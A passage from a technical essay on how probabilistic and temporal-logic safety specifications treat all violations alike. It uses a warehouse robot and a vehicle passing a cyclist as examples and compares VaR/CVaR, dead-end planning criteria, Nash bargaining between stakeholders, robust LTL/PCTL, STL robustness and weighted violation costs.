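The VaR limit requires at least £90 with probability 0.9, so the investor must raise their wealth to £90 in either the poor year or the terrible one. Adding the missing £10 in the poor year costs £1.25, at 12.5p per pound, while adding the missing £40 in the terrible year costs £8, at 20p per pound. The investor therefore insures against the poor year and pays for it by holding a little less in the other two, which makes the terrible year worse.

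The same thing happens in Basak and Shapiro's model, which has a continuous range of states. When the limit binds, the investor insures the moderately bad states up to exactly the floor and leaves the very worst ones uninsured. The uninsured states have a total probability of exactly α, the most the limit allows. The investor's preferences and wealth don't affect which states are left uninsured.

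Before the final date, the investor also behaves somewhat like the gambler. When the market has fallen so far that they may end up below the floor, they put more of their money into shares than they would with no limit, because a rebound could still bring them back above the floor. If the market falls much further, they return to their ordinary portfolio.

In the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated, expected losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger with a VaR limit than with no limit. Their alternative limits the expected size of losses below the floor, valued at market prices. This is close to CVaR, but CVaR averages over a fixed fraction of the worst cases and doesn't use the price weights. In the last column of the table, the investor must keep the expected loss under this alternative measure to £5 or less, and their wealth in a terrible year rises to £65. Basak and Shapiro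 found that losses in the worst states were often two to ten times as large under VaR as under their alternative, though the ratio depends heavily on how strict the second limit is.

The result assumes that investors can buy protection against any state at a market price, that prices move continuously, and that the limit applies on a single date. Basak and Shapiro report that much of the result survives when the limit applies repeatedly. The comparison of expected losses also assumes constant relative risk aversion, a constant interest rate and a constant reward for bearing market risk. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps to such a model and found that the investor moves towards insuring every state, which reduces the problem.

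For a robot, the most important assumption is that the worst violations are the hardest to prevent. This is often plausible. A small safety margin may be enough to protect people who walk slowly into the aisle, but the robot may have to crawl past every shelf to protect someone who runs out from behind one. A designer who wants speed and is allowed a 1% chance of violation will use that allowance to leave the runners unprotected. But if one cheap gate would keep people away from the stretch of aisle where the robot moves fastest, the same designer would install it first, and the limit would prevent the worst injuries.

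Replacing the limit with one on CVaR takes the size of violations into account, but it can make the computation much harder. In Wang and Chapman's simulations of a stormwater system, optimising an exponential utility took 10 minutes and optimising CVaR took 136 hours, both on 30 processor cores. They hadn't written the code for speed, but part of the gap is inherent. To minimise the CVaR of a total cost, a controller generally has to track the cost so far as well as its current state, whereas maximising the probability of staying in a safe region requires only the current state.

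### Indifference after a violation

Algorithms that maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula usually combine the model of the system with an automaton, a machine that reads the trace and records whatever the formula depends on. For G ¬walkway, the automaton has two states. It starts in "no entry yet", moves to "rejected" the first time the robot is in the walkway, and never leaves "rejected" after that. Each state of the combined model, called the product, pairs a robot state with an automaton state.

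The algorithm then gives every product state a value, which is the highest probability of satisfying the formula from there. Wang and Chapman describe the calculation for the task of staying inside a region K for a fixed number of steps. It works backwards from the last step, using

V(x) = max over actions of [ 1_K(x) × E[V(next state)] ]

where 1_K(x) is 1 if x is inside K and 0 if it is outside. Outside K, the expression in brackets is 0 for every action. A robot that has strayed into the walkway gets 0 for backing out, 0 for stalling and 0 for driving into someone. All the actions tie for the maximum, so the choice falls to the software's tie-breaking rule, which might simply take the first action on the programmer's list.

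This case differs from the vehicle's gamble, where accelerating gives a strictly higher satisfaction probability. Here several policies tie for the highest probability, so a designer can choose the one that does least harm after a violation without lowering that probability. But this only breaks ties, so the vehicle would still accelerate.

Designers can also hand control to an emergency routine as soon as a violation occurs, so that the robot's behaviour in the walkway is no longer arbitrary. But unless the objective includes the routine's outcome, the routine still doesn't affect where the optimiser lets the robot take risks. Straying into an empty stretch of walkway, where the routine almost always works, counts as the same failure as straying into a crowd.

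How indifferent the controller is depends on the formula. Under F docked, a robot that strays into the walkway can still succeed, so the controller steers it out to dock. Under ¬walkway U docked, entering the walkway before docking rules out success, and nothing the robot does afterwards, including delivering its pallet, changes the satisfaction probability.

### When the goal may be out of reach

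Researchers in AI planning face a similar difficulty with goals. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle pointed out that goals alone do not determine which action to choose, and that utilities are a better basis for choosing but lack many of the computational advantages of goals. Much of the later work tries to keep those advantages while describing failure in more detail.

The standard planning problem is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. It breaks down if the agent can't be sure of avoiding dead ends, states from which it can't reach the goal. An agent stuck in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so every policy may have infinite expected cost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, offer two solutions.

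The first is a finite penalty, D, for failing to reach the goal. The paper's example is a trip to a concert in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get you there on time, while a much cheaper airline ticket involves a connection you might miss. If missing the concert costs only the price of the concert ticket, the airline is the sensible choice.

Charging D only in dead ends has an odd effect. Suppose a state has one action, which costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise to a dead end. Its expected cost is

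ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

which makes it worse than a dead end, although the goal is still possible. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and pay D whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least D.

Their second solution treats failure as infinitely bad, as death might be for a climber on Everest. The agent first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then chooses among the policies that do so by minimising the expected cost of successful runs. This gives the specification strict priority over everything else, so the agent will accept any increase in expected cost for the slightest gain in probability.

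For any given problem, a large enough penalty D leads to the same policies as an infinite one, but how large it must be depends on the problem. Suppose one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second. Any higher D favours the second. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, though they say a suitable value is usually easy to guess. They used 500 for all their test problems, and with it the finite-penalty version ran at least ten times as fast as the infinite-penalty one.

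Neither solution distinguishes between dead ends. Someone has to choose the finite penalty D, and the same D applies to every way of failing. An infinite penalty removes that choice but provides no basis for choosing an action in a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues set the second criterion to 0 there for every policy, so all policies tie, and their algorithms return actions only for states from which the goal is still reachable.

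*Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) distinguishes between failures. A co-safe formula, such as F docked, can be satisfied by a finite part of a trace, whatever happens afterwards. In the paper, a robot has to visit a set of rooms, some of which may turn out to be inaccessible. It first maximises the probability of finishing the task, then its progress towards finishing when that isn't possible, and finally minimises cost. The second objective still favours visiting the other rooms when one door is locked.

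Someone still has to decide what counts as progress. Visiting four rooms out of five may be nearly as good as visiting all five, or nearly useless if the fifth was the one that mattered. Progress is also a poor measure of harm. The formula ¬walkway U docked is co-safe, but once the robot enters the walkway before docking, it can make no further progress towards satisfying the formula, so backing out and hitting someone count the same.

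*Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach to general LTL formulas, including tasks that continue forever. In one example, a robot must keep returning to two bases while avoiding obstacles, but obstacles surround one base, so no policy can satisfy the formula. The method relaxes the product so that the robot can depart from the task for a penalty. Its priorities, in order, are to satisfy the formula with the desired probability, to violate it as little as possible, and to keep down the cost of moving. The user must supply the desired probability, and the measure of violation must reflect how bad each departure is. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues) also penalises violations.

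Strict priorities don't allow trade-offs, and a criterion called GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics) was designed to permit them. It gives each run a utility of

u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't

where C is the run's total cost, u falls as cost rises, and K is a bonus for reaching the goal. The policy with the highest expected utility wins. As *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* explains, GUBS ranks runs that reach the goal above those that don't, yet it doesn't always favour the policy with the highest probability of reaching it.

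If u(C) = e⁻ᶜ in the last example, a run stuck in a dead end has infinite cost and therefore a utility of 0. With K = 1, the reliable action has an expected utility of 1.05 and the lower-cost action 0.68. With K = 0.1, the figures are 0.15 and 0.23, so the lower-cost action has the higher expected utility even though it fails half the time. A person must therefore choose both K and the shape of u, which determines the attitude to risk about cost. Crispino, Freire and Delgado recommend GUBS for problems with unavoidable dead ends, but the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated, which makes policies harder to compute.

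GUBS distinguishes much more finely among successes than among failures. If every step costs something, all runs that never reach the goal have infinite cost and get the same lowest utility, just as all failures count the same under satisfaction probability.

None of these criteria would automatically stop the vehicle from accelerating. If the goal is to pass the cyclist at a distance of at least one metre, a close pass and a collision are both dead ends. Under strict priority, the vehicle accelerates because doing so reaches the goal with probability 0.3, compared with 0 for braking. With a single penalty D for dead ends, the expected penalty is D for braking and 0.7D for accelerating. Under GUBS, braking gets the lowest possible utility.

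The designer could set separate penalties for the two failures. Braking would then be better whenever the penalty for a close pass is less than 0.7 times the penalty for a collision. Alternatively, the designer could make the goal "pass without contact" and penalise the missing 20 centimetres separately. If the goal took strict priority over that penalty, the vehicle would brake, since braking avoids contact for certain. But it would also accept any number of close passes to reduce the probability of a collision by one in a billion. To avoid both extremes, someone has to say how many close passes are as bad as one collision, and a person who gives a close pass a utility of 0.9 would say ten.

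## How the collapse changes a bargain between stakeholders

Different people will answer that question differently, and someone then has to choose one policy for all of them. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. John Nash proposed the best-known solution in 1950. Each party has a vNM utility for every possible agreement, and a fallback takes effect if they fail to agree. If an agreement x gives the parties utilities u₁(x) and u₂(x), and the fallback gives them d₁ and d₂, the Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

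(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

Both gains must be at least zero, and the parties may agree on a lottery.

Nash proved that only this rule has all four of the properties that Roth and Malouf list. No other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other. If the problem is the same for both parties, they get equal utilities. Removing agreements that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome. Finally, replacing a party's utility function with an equivalent one doesn't change the agreement. For example, if we multiply one party's utilities by ten and add three, that party's gain from every agreement becomes ten times as large. Every product also becomes ten times as large, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

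It is easy to read too much into the last property. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) infers from it that the Nash solution "cannot see how risk averse anyone is", but the paper's own example shows the opposite. Two people divide £100 and get nothing if they disagree. If both are risk-neutral, they get £50 each. Now let one of them be risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of their share. If x is the other person's fraction of the money, the Nash solution maximises

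x × √(1 − x)

which gives x = 2/3. The risk-averse person gets £33. At an equal split, one more pound would raise the risk-neutral person's utility by 2% and the other's by only 1%, so moving money to the risk-neutral person increases the product. Unlike a change of scale or zero point, taking the square root changes the person's preferences among lotteries, and so it changes the bargain too.

### A pedestrian and an operator

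Suppose the warehouse robot's operator and a pedestrian who uses the walkway have to choose between policies A and B from earlier. A's violations are all brief entries into the walkway, and B's are all injuries. If the operator and pedestrian can't agree, the warehouse keeps its old robot, which injures someone in 5% of runs and never enters the walkway in the rest.

The pedestrian and the operator both assign a utility of 0 to an injury and 1 to a run with no entry. The pedestrian assigns 0.9 to a brief entry, but the operator, who must halt work after any entry, assigns it only 0.2. The operator would therefore accept a 79% chance of an injury, with no entry otherwise, to avoid a certain brief entry. This preference is callous, but an operator might have it if insurance paid for injuries and not for stoppages.

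| Utility function | Policy A | Policy B | Old robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either party, under the collapse | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Pedestrian | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Operator | 0.968 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The pedestrian prefers A, but under the collapse the two stakeholders seem to agree that B is better and to have nothing to bargain over.

Suppose a lottery chooses policy A with probability q and policy B otherwise. Compared with the old robot, the pedestrian gains 0.03 + 0.016q and the operator gains 0.03 − 0.012q. The product of these gains is largest at q = 0.3125, where the pedestrian gains 0.035 and the operator gains 0.02625. The parties could draw lots once or run A on five shifts in every sixteen. In a thousand runs, the mixture would injure about fourteen people, compared with twenty under B alone.

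This false unanimity doesn't depend on the numbers. If everyone's utility is 1 for satisfying a given formula and 0 for violating it, everyone ranks policies by the same probability, so they can't disagree. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, notes that theories like Nash's likewise treat all bargainers alike in the two-prize lottery experiments. The experimenters wanted this, but people who score a robot by one formula usually haven't asked whether its neighbours are alike.

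Choosing a different bargaining rule doesn't help if the utilities have already collapsed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have obtained, and the egalitarian solution maximises the smaller gain. With graded utilities the rules disagree:

| Rule | Probability of A, graded utilities | Probability of A, under the collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
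| Nash | 0.31 | 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.47 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 0 |

Stakeholders might reasonably argue about which of these rules is fair, but under the collapse they would have no reason to.

The collapse can also give the fallback the wrong value. Suppose the old robot's violations were all brief entries. Its satisfaction probability would still be 0.95, but it would now be worth 0.995 to the pedestrian and 0.96 to the operator. The pedestrian would rather keep it than accept B, and the Nash solution would be to use A all the time. An adviser who saw only satisfaction probabilities would still recommend B and could not explain why the pedestrian refused it.

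### Does risk aversion weaken a bargainer?

The £100 example is a case of a general theorem, which Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate it. When people bargain over sure outcomes, replacing one of them with someone more risk-averse makes the opponent better off. This holds for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. (In the example, the latter gives the risk-averse person £38 instead of £33.)

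Robot policies are lotteries, however, and some of their outcomes are worse than no agreement. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) showed that risk aversion can be an advantage in such cases. The more a person dislikes the risk in an agreement, the better the terms must be for them to accept it.

The pedestrian is in this position. Suppose A is worth g more than B to the pedestrian and l less than B to the operator. Then the Nash solution uses A with probability

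q = 0.015 × (1/l − 1/g)

or with the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. (The 0.015 is half of the 0.03 that each party gains from B.) Someone more risk-averse about injury gives a brief entry a higher utility, because they are less willing to gamble on an injury to avoid one. If the pedestrian's utility for a brief entry rises from 0.9 to 1, g rises from 0.016 to 0.02 and q from 0.3125 to 0.5. If it falls to 0.8, q is 0. So the more risk-averse pedestrian gets more of the policy they want. Roth and Rothblum worked out exactly when risk aversion helps, hurts or makes no difference, but only for fallbacks that involve no uncertainty. The old robot doesn't qualify, so here the direction comes from the calculation.

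Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker tested the prediction in experiments that Roth describes. They first measured risk aversion with choices such as $5 for certain or a lottery between $16 and $4. They then paired more risk-averse people with less risk-averse ones to bargain over lottery tickets for a large prize. Losing the lottery paid less than failing to agree in one game and more in the other. The theory predicts that the more risk-averse player will get better terms in the first game than in the second, and the results supported it. The effect was smaller than some others in this line of experiments, such as the tendency to split the expected money equally. The experiments also used modest prizes and did not involve bargaining over outcomes such as injuries.

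Rausser and Simon show that the theorem about sure outcomes fails if we relax the definition of "more risk-averse" only slightly. A person can be more averse than another to every risk except those that involve a breakdown of talks or something nearly as bad, and still be the tougher bargainer against everyone. The Nash solution depends on how people feel about risks among bad outcomes. A yes-or-no specification merges those outcomes, so the collapse may discard the part of the utility function that matters most to the bargain.

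The other reason is that expected utility uses one curve to represent both a person's attitude to risk and how much they value each extra pound. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find it odd that risk aversion should affect how a dollar is divided when the resulting division involves no risk. They redo the analysis with Yaari's dual theory, in which people value money in proportion to its amount and express their attitude to risk by weighting probabilities. If both bargainers are risk-averse, the degree of risk aversion then makes no difference to the Nash solution. If both are risk-loving, the one who becomes more risk-loving loses. Predicting who will do well in a negotiation therefore requires knowing which theory describes the bargainers. The false unanimity doesn't depend on this, because the pedestrian and the operator rank A and B differently before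 any bargaining starts.

### Misreported severities

A practical objection is that people can lie about severity. The operator in the example can claim that a brief entry is worth only 0.1. The formula then gives q = 0, so the robot always uses B, and the operator's true expected utility rises from 0.976 to 0.98. The pedestrian can also lie, by claiming that brief entries are harmless, which raises q to 0.5 if the operator is honest. Whatever the other side reports, the operator can't do better than to report 0 and the pedestrian can't do better than to report 1. If both do so, the robot always uses B.

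Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed bargaining as a game in which each party chooses which utility function to report. When dividing £100, the risk-averse person would do better to pose as risk-neutral and collect £50. However, Osborne found, in a model of bargaining as a war of attrition, that a person may want to seem more risk-averse than they are, as the pedestrian does here.

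A yes-or-no specification has the advantage that nobody has to reveal a utility, which helps especially where the parties distrust each other. They agree on a sentence such as "the robot never enters the walkway", and an auditor checks it against the log. However, someone has to choose the sentence. Insisting on G ¬walkway as the only specification favours B and is equivalent to the lie that most benefits the operator, that a brief entry is as bad as an injury. Insisting on G ¬collision favours A and is equivalent to the pedestrian's lie, that a brief entry is as good as no entry. Whoever drafts the specification can therefore get the outcome they want without stating a false utility, and the other side may not notice that the choice mattered.

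The parties can keep most of the advantage by agreeing on both formulas, since an auditor can check each one against the same log. As in the earlier weighted sums, the pedestrian's weights are 0.9 for G ¬collision and 0.1 for G ¬walkway, and the operator's are 0.2 and 0.8. The parties can misreport only their weights, and outside evidence can constrain some of these. For example, the operator's accounts should show what a stoppage costs.

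Another objection is that one person's severity scores aren't comparable with another's. An injury scores 0 for both parties, but it might mean a broken leg for the pedestrian and an insurance claim for the operator. This is a serious problem for anyone who adds the scores. The totals are 1.964 for A and 1.960 for B, which favours A, but halving the operator's unit of utility doubles the operator's scores and gives B the higher total. The Nash solution avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the units.

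Real bargainers may not accept a rule that ignores such comparisons. In one of Nydegger and Owen's experiments, which Roth and Malouf review, pairs of students divided sixty poker chips worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. If money measures utility, the Nash solution is thirty chips each. All ten pairs instead gave forty chips to the first player and twenty to the second, so that both got forty cents. Roth and Malouf found a similar tendency in their own games, where players with prizes of $1.25 and $3.75 divided lottery tickets. The player with the smaller prize got about two thirds of the tickets on average when both knew the prizes, but about half when each knew only their own. A pedestrian who knows what is at stake for the operator would probably bring up the broken leg. The collapse doesn't address that complaint either, since it also gives an injury 0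 for everyone.

### ARIA's work on combining preferences

In October 2024, Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, which funds work on proven safety bounds for AI, invited proposals on how society should set the specifications. The open problems included finding "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals, preferences and tolerance of risk can't be reconciled, and eliciting societal risk curves, with severity measured in deaths. These problems involve both severity and attitudes to risk, which a single satisfaction probability leaves out.

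The call suggested, for instance, combining several reach-avoid specifications into one function that scores whole trajectories. A reach-avoid specification, such as ¬walkway U docked, requires the system to reach a goal while staying out of some region. Such a function can grade violations, but it may not be enough to carry out a bargain. For the pedestrian and the operator, A is the best policy if the shared score for a brief entry is above 0.5, and B is the best if it is below. At exactly 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them tie. No score makes the mixture that uses A on five shifts in sixteen the only best policy, so the designers would have to impose that mixture separately or have the optimiser maximise the product of the gains.

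According to Dalrymple's programme page, one of the six teams ARIA funded is led by Markus Brill and works on aggregating safety preferences with methods from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. That project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on which options a society should consent to at all. In the paper, each person assigns every option a utility and also says which options are acceptable.

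They collect both because counting approvals loses information, much as the collapse does. If 30% of people disapprove of an option, the count is the same whether they mildly dislike it and agree on little else or form a group that ranks it near the bottom. Their basic remedy lets a group of s people out of n block an option if every member disapproves of it and prefers more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it. With ten options, 30 people out of 100 could block one that they all rank in the bottom two. A modified version divides s by the number of people who approve of the option instead of by n. If the other 70 all approve, the group could block any option that its members all rank in the bottom four. Under this version, no option passes without the approval of at least half the population.

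Dong and colleagues compared these rules on five datasets. In 50 of 319 votes on AI answers to ethical questions, and in 37 of 60 simulated votes based on a survey about allocating kidneys, simple majority approval let through at least one option that a minority could have blocked under the basic rule. The basic rule passed something that fewer than half the voters approved of in 52 of the 319 votes and all 60 of the kidney votes. The modified rule avoided both faults.

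Unlike Nash's solution, the rules produce a list of permissible options and leave the final choice to a later stage. They assume truthful reports and use only each person's ranking and approvals, so the size of a utility difference doesn't count. But severity still matters if the options are robot policies, because how people rank A and B depends on how bad they think a brief entry is. If a survey described the policies only by their satisfaction probabilities, the pedestrian would probably rank B first, and no voting rule applied afterwards could correct that.

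## Logics that distinguish degrees of violation

Logicians and control engineers have developed several languages that grade violations. Some need only the specification from the designer, while others also need penalties or weights. Most of the inventors wanted systems that cope with faults, or a score that an optimiser can improve step by step, rather than a measure of harm, and their grades reflect those aims.

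### Five truth values for "always"

Engineers often write specifications that constrain a system only if its environment meets some assumption. For example, a specification might say that if nobody ever steps into the aisle, the robot must never enter the walkway. In LTL, "if φ then ψ" is true whenever φ is false. Once somebody has stepped into the aisle, even for a moment, the robot can stay in the walkway for the rest of the day and still satisfy the specification.

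Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted a small violation of the assumption to lead to at most a small violation of the guarantee, so they had to define "small". Their logic, robust LTL, keeps the formulas of LTL but replaces true and false with five truth values, each a string of four bits. For "always p", the bits record whether p holds

- at every step (G p),
- at every step from some point on (F G p),
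- infinitely often (G F p), and
- at least once (F p).

Each condition implies the next, so only five strings can occur:

| Value | What p does along the trace |
| --- | --- |
| 1111 | never fails |
| 0111 | fails at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | fails infinitely often and holds infinitely often |
| 0001 | holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | never holds |

"If φ then ψ" is now fully true only if ψ's value is at least as high as φ's. So if people step into the aisle a few times and then stay out, the robot may enter the walkway a few times but must eventually stay out too.

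The designer supplies no costs or rankings, so the five values must come from the logic itself. We can write a trace as a sequence with 1 for each step at which p holds and 0 for each step at which it fails. Nayak, Neider and colleagues explain in *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) that the truth of "always p" depends on the number of 0s and 1s, not their order. Swapping neighbouring steps can turn any trace into one of five patterns: all 1s, some 0s and then 1s forever, 0s and 1s alternating forever, some 1s and then 0s forever, or all 0s. Tabuada and Neider show that no formula that uses only "always" and "eventually" and ignores order can divide these patterns further, so a trace with one failure gets the same value, 0111, as a trace with ten thousand.

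Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Being Correct Is Not Enough* that robust LTL distinguishes only between zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations. They also reduced the computation needed to check many robust LTL formulas. To check a formula with n distinct subformulas, a program builds an automaton whose size grows like 2ⁿ for LTL and 5ⁿ for robust LTL. They reduced 5ⁿ to 3ⁿ for a large class of formulas.

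### Three chains under a 0.99 threshold

*Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) applies the same idea to PCTL. In robust PCTL, the four bits of P≥0.99 [ G p ] record whether each of the four conditions holds with probability at least 0.99. The first bit is the ordinary PCTL verdict. A model checker can compute each probability using an automaton with at most three states, and Zimmermann proved that model checking takes polynomial time, as it does for PCTL.

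To see what they measure, consider three Markov chains:

- **Collision, then work resumes.** In 5% of runs, a robot hits someone once. It then goes back to work and never hits anyone again. Here p is "no collision".
- **Faulty lamp.** In every run, a warning lamp keeps failing and coming back on, forever. Here p is "the lamp works".
- **Collision, then the model stops.** The robot hits someone in 5% of runs, as before, but the modeller ends the run there, so the collision state repeats forever. Again p is "no collision".

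| Chain | G p | F G p | G F p | F p | Value at 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision, then work resumes | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0111 |
| Faulty lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0011 |
| Collision, then the model stops | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0001 |

The lamp gets a lower value than the robot that injures people and then resumes work. A specification that requires both "no collision" and "the lamp works" gets the lower of their two values, 0011, so preventing every collision would not raise the specification's value.

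The two collision chains describe the same injuries at the same rate, and their grades differ only because one modeller let the robot resume and the other did not. The grade depends on how often and for how long p fails in the model. This is a poor guide to harm when a brief event has lasting effects, such as an injury that may persist for years after the robot has left the collision state.

The ranking of the policies also depends on the probability threshold. Policy A violates G ¬walkway by briefly entering the walkway in 4% of runs, and policy B violates it through collisions in 2% of runs, each of which ends the run. With a threshold of 0.99, A gets 0111 and B gets 0001, so A ranks higher, as the warehouse manager would prefer. With a threshold of 0.97, A still gets 0111 but B gets 1111 and ranks above it, because each of B's four probabilities is at least 0.98. If the model let the robot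 resume work after a collision, both policies would get 0111 at the 0.99 threshold.

A long blockage also gets the same grade as a brief entry, since both eventually end, though a formula with a recovery deadline would separate them. An engineer can keep more information by reporting the four probabilities instead of the five-valued verdict. These are ordinary satisfaction probabilities for four nested specifications, so a stakeholder could take a weighted sum of them, as with the manager's three formulas. But the four conditions would still sort runs by how often p fails, so a stakeholder concerned about injuries would need a formula that describes them.

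### Distance from the boundary

Signal temporal logic (STL) grades violations by distance. Its simplest formulas say that some function h of the system's state is at least 0, for example that the robot is at least 0 metres outside the walkway. Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and" and "or", and with G and F over time intervals. ("Until" is also available.) The robustness value ρ follows the structure of the formula:

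| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
| --- | --- |
| h ≥ 0 | h at time t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ ("and") | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ ("or") | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) from t + a to t + b |

A positive value means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. Suppose the robot must stay out of the walkway for four minutes and come within one metre of the bay at some point during them. Let d be its distance outside the walkway in metres (negative inside), and let b be 1 minus its distance from the bay. The specification is

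G[0,4] (d ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,4] (b ≥ 0)

and a run might produce these readings:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| b | −30 | −20 | −12 | −5 | 0.5 |

The "always" part takes the smallest d, which is −0.4. The "eventually" part takes the largest b, which is 0.5. The "and" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness value is −0.4.

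Because the rules use only minimums and maximums, a single reading determines the result. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, describe two effects, which earlier work named locality and masking. Locality means the value depends on the signal at one instant. If the robot were still 0.4 metres inside the walkway at minute 3, the value would remain −0.4. Masking means the most extreme part of a formula hides the rest. If the robot also stopped 1.3 metres from the bay, the "eventually" part would be −0.3, but the overall value would remain −0.4, even though the robot would now fail at both tasks.

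Masking also makes the result depend on units. If a vehicle exceeds a speed limit by 5 km/h and comes 2 metres too close to a cyclist, the minimum is −5, from the speed violation. If speed is measured in metres per second, the excess is about 1.4, so the minimum is −2, from the distance violation. The designer's choice of units therefore sets priorities between the requirements, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

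*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) has an example in which a delivery robot must visit two regions on time and avoid two others. A path that cuts through a forbidden region has a robustness value of −0.15, one that barely avoids it has 0.01, and four that pass it at a comfortable distance all have 0.25. STL's robustness value is well suited to choosing paths that will survive small disturbances.

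Robustness works as a measure of harm only when harm grows with the distance. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, take a negative value to show how severely a run violates the specification. That is reasonable if h measures the harmful quantity, such as how far a battery exceeds its safe temperature, but much less reasonable for the walkway. A robot that goes 0.4 metres into an empty walkway gets −0.4, while one that goes 0.1 metres in and breaks somebody's ankle gets −0.1. Defining h by the force of contact would fix this example, but a designer would still have to decide how much force is as bad as a twenty-minute blockage.

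Some versions of robustness don't grade violations at all. The delivery-robot paper also defines a robustness degree, which is the distance between a run and the nearest violating run. Every violating run therefore has degree 0, however severe the violation. The paper then applies risk measures such as CVaR, the average over the worst cases, to the negative of this degree. If 1% of runs violate the specification, the average cost over that tail is 0 whether the runs miss the limit by a centimetre or by ten metres. The definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to measure how much disturbance a system can take before it fails. Fainekos and Pappas's original definition uses a signed distance, which does grade violations.

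Other measures try to count duration as well. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider a car that must leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two trajectories that go equally far out of the lane have the same ordinary robustness value, even if one returns much sooner. Their new measure looks at each moment of a violation and adds the depth at that moment to

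w × (time since the violation began) / (planning horizon)

and takes the largest total. With a ten-second horizon and w = 1, a car that stays half a metre out of its lane for two seconds has a violation of 0.7, and one that does so for eight seconds has 1.3. The designer chooses w. Here, w = 1 means that ten seconds outside the lane are as bad as one extra metre.

Averaging over time would also make duration count, but applying the same averaging to "and" can hide a serious violation. For example, Halder and colleagues describe a measure that combines scores of −100 and 0.1 on two specifications into a score of about −50. They avoid this by combining depth and duration within each basic condition and keeping the minimum for "and".

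### Costs set by the designer

A designer can also put a price on each kind of violation. Lahijanian and colleagues use the example of a robot that must not go on the carpets until it has reached the slippers:

¬carpet U slippers

In the example, the robot can reach the slippers only by crossing a carpet. The user gives "carpet" a weight of 1 and "slippers" a weight of 10. A weighted automaton compares the robot's trace with a satisfying trace of the same length, step by step, and adds the weight of every proposition on which they differ. The lowest total over all satisfying traces is the robot's distance to satisfaction. Crossing the carpet gives a distance of 1, while staying put gives 10 because the closest satisfying trace has the robot at the slippers. The robot therefore crosses the carpet, as the user wants. A variant for tasks that depend on each other counts only the difference with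 the largest weight at each step.

The same method can price the warehouse formula ¬walkway U docked. Let "walkway" cost 1 and "docked" cost 10:

| Run | Distance to satisfaction |
| --- | --- |
| No entry | 0 |
| Brief entry | 1 |
| Long blockage | 1 |
| Collision | 10 |
| Parks in the aisle forever | 10 |

The blockage gets no larger a penalty than the brief entry because the method adds a step to the trace only when the robot's region changes, so twenty minutes in the walkway count as one step. The collision gets the same penalty as parking because of how "until" works. The automaton can match the run, for a penalty of 10, with a trace in which the robot docks at the first step. The formula permits anything after docking, so the rest of the run adds no penalty, and no run's total can exceed 10. A collision therefore still gets a penalty of 10 even if the designer adds "no collision" to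 the left of the "until" and gives it a penalty of 1,000.

Minimum-violation planning avoids this ceiling by using several formulas. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, assign a reward to each formula and look for the trace whose satisfied formulas have the largest total reward. The manager's three weighted specifications fit this format, with the weights as rewards.

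Tůmová and colleagues plan for a robot that moves deterministically. They cite an earlier method for MDPs that multiplies each reward by the probability of satisfying the formula. With the manager's weights, that method would maximise her expected utility, but its running time is exponential in the size of the automata.

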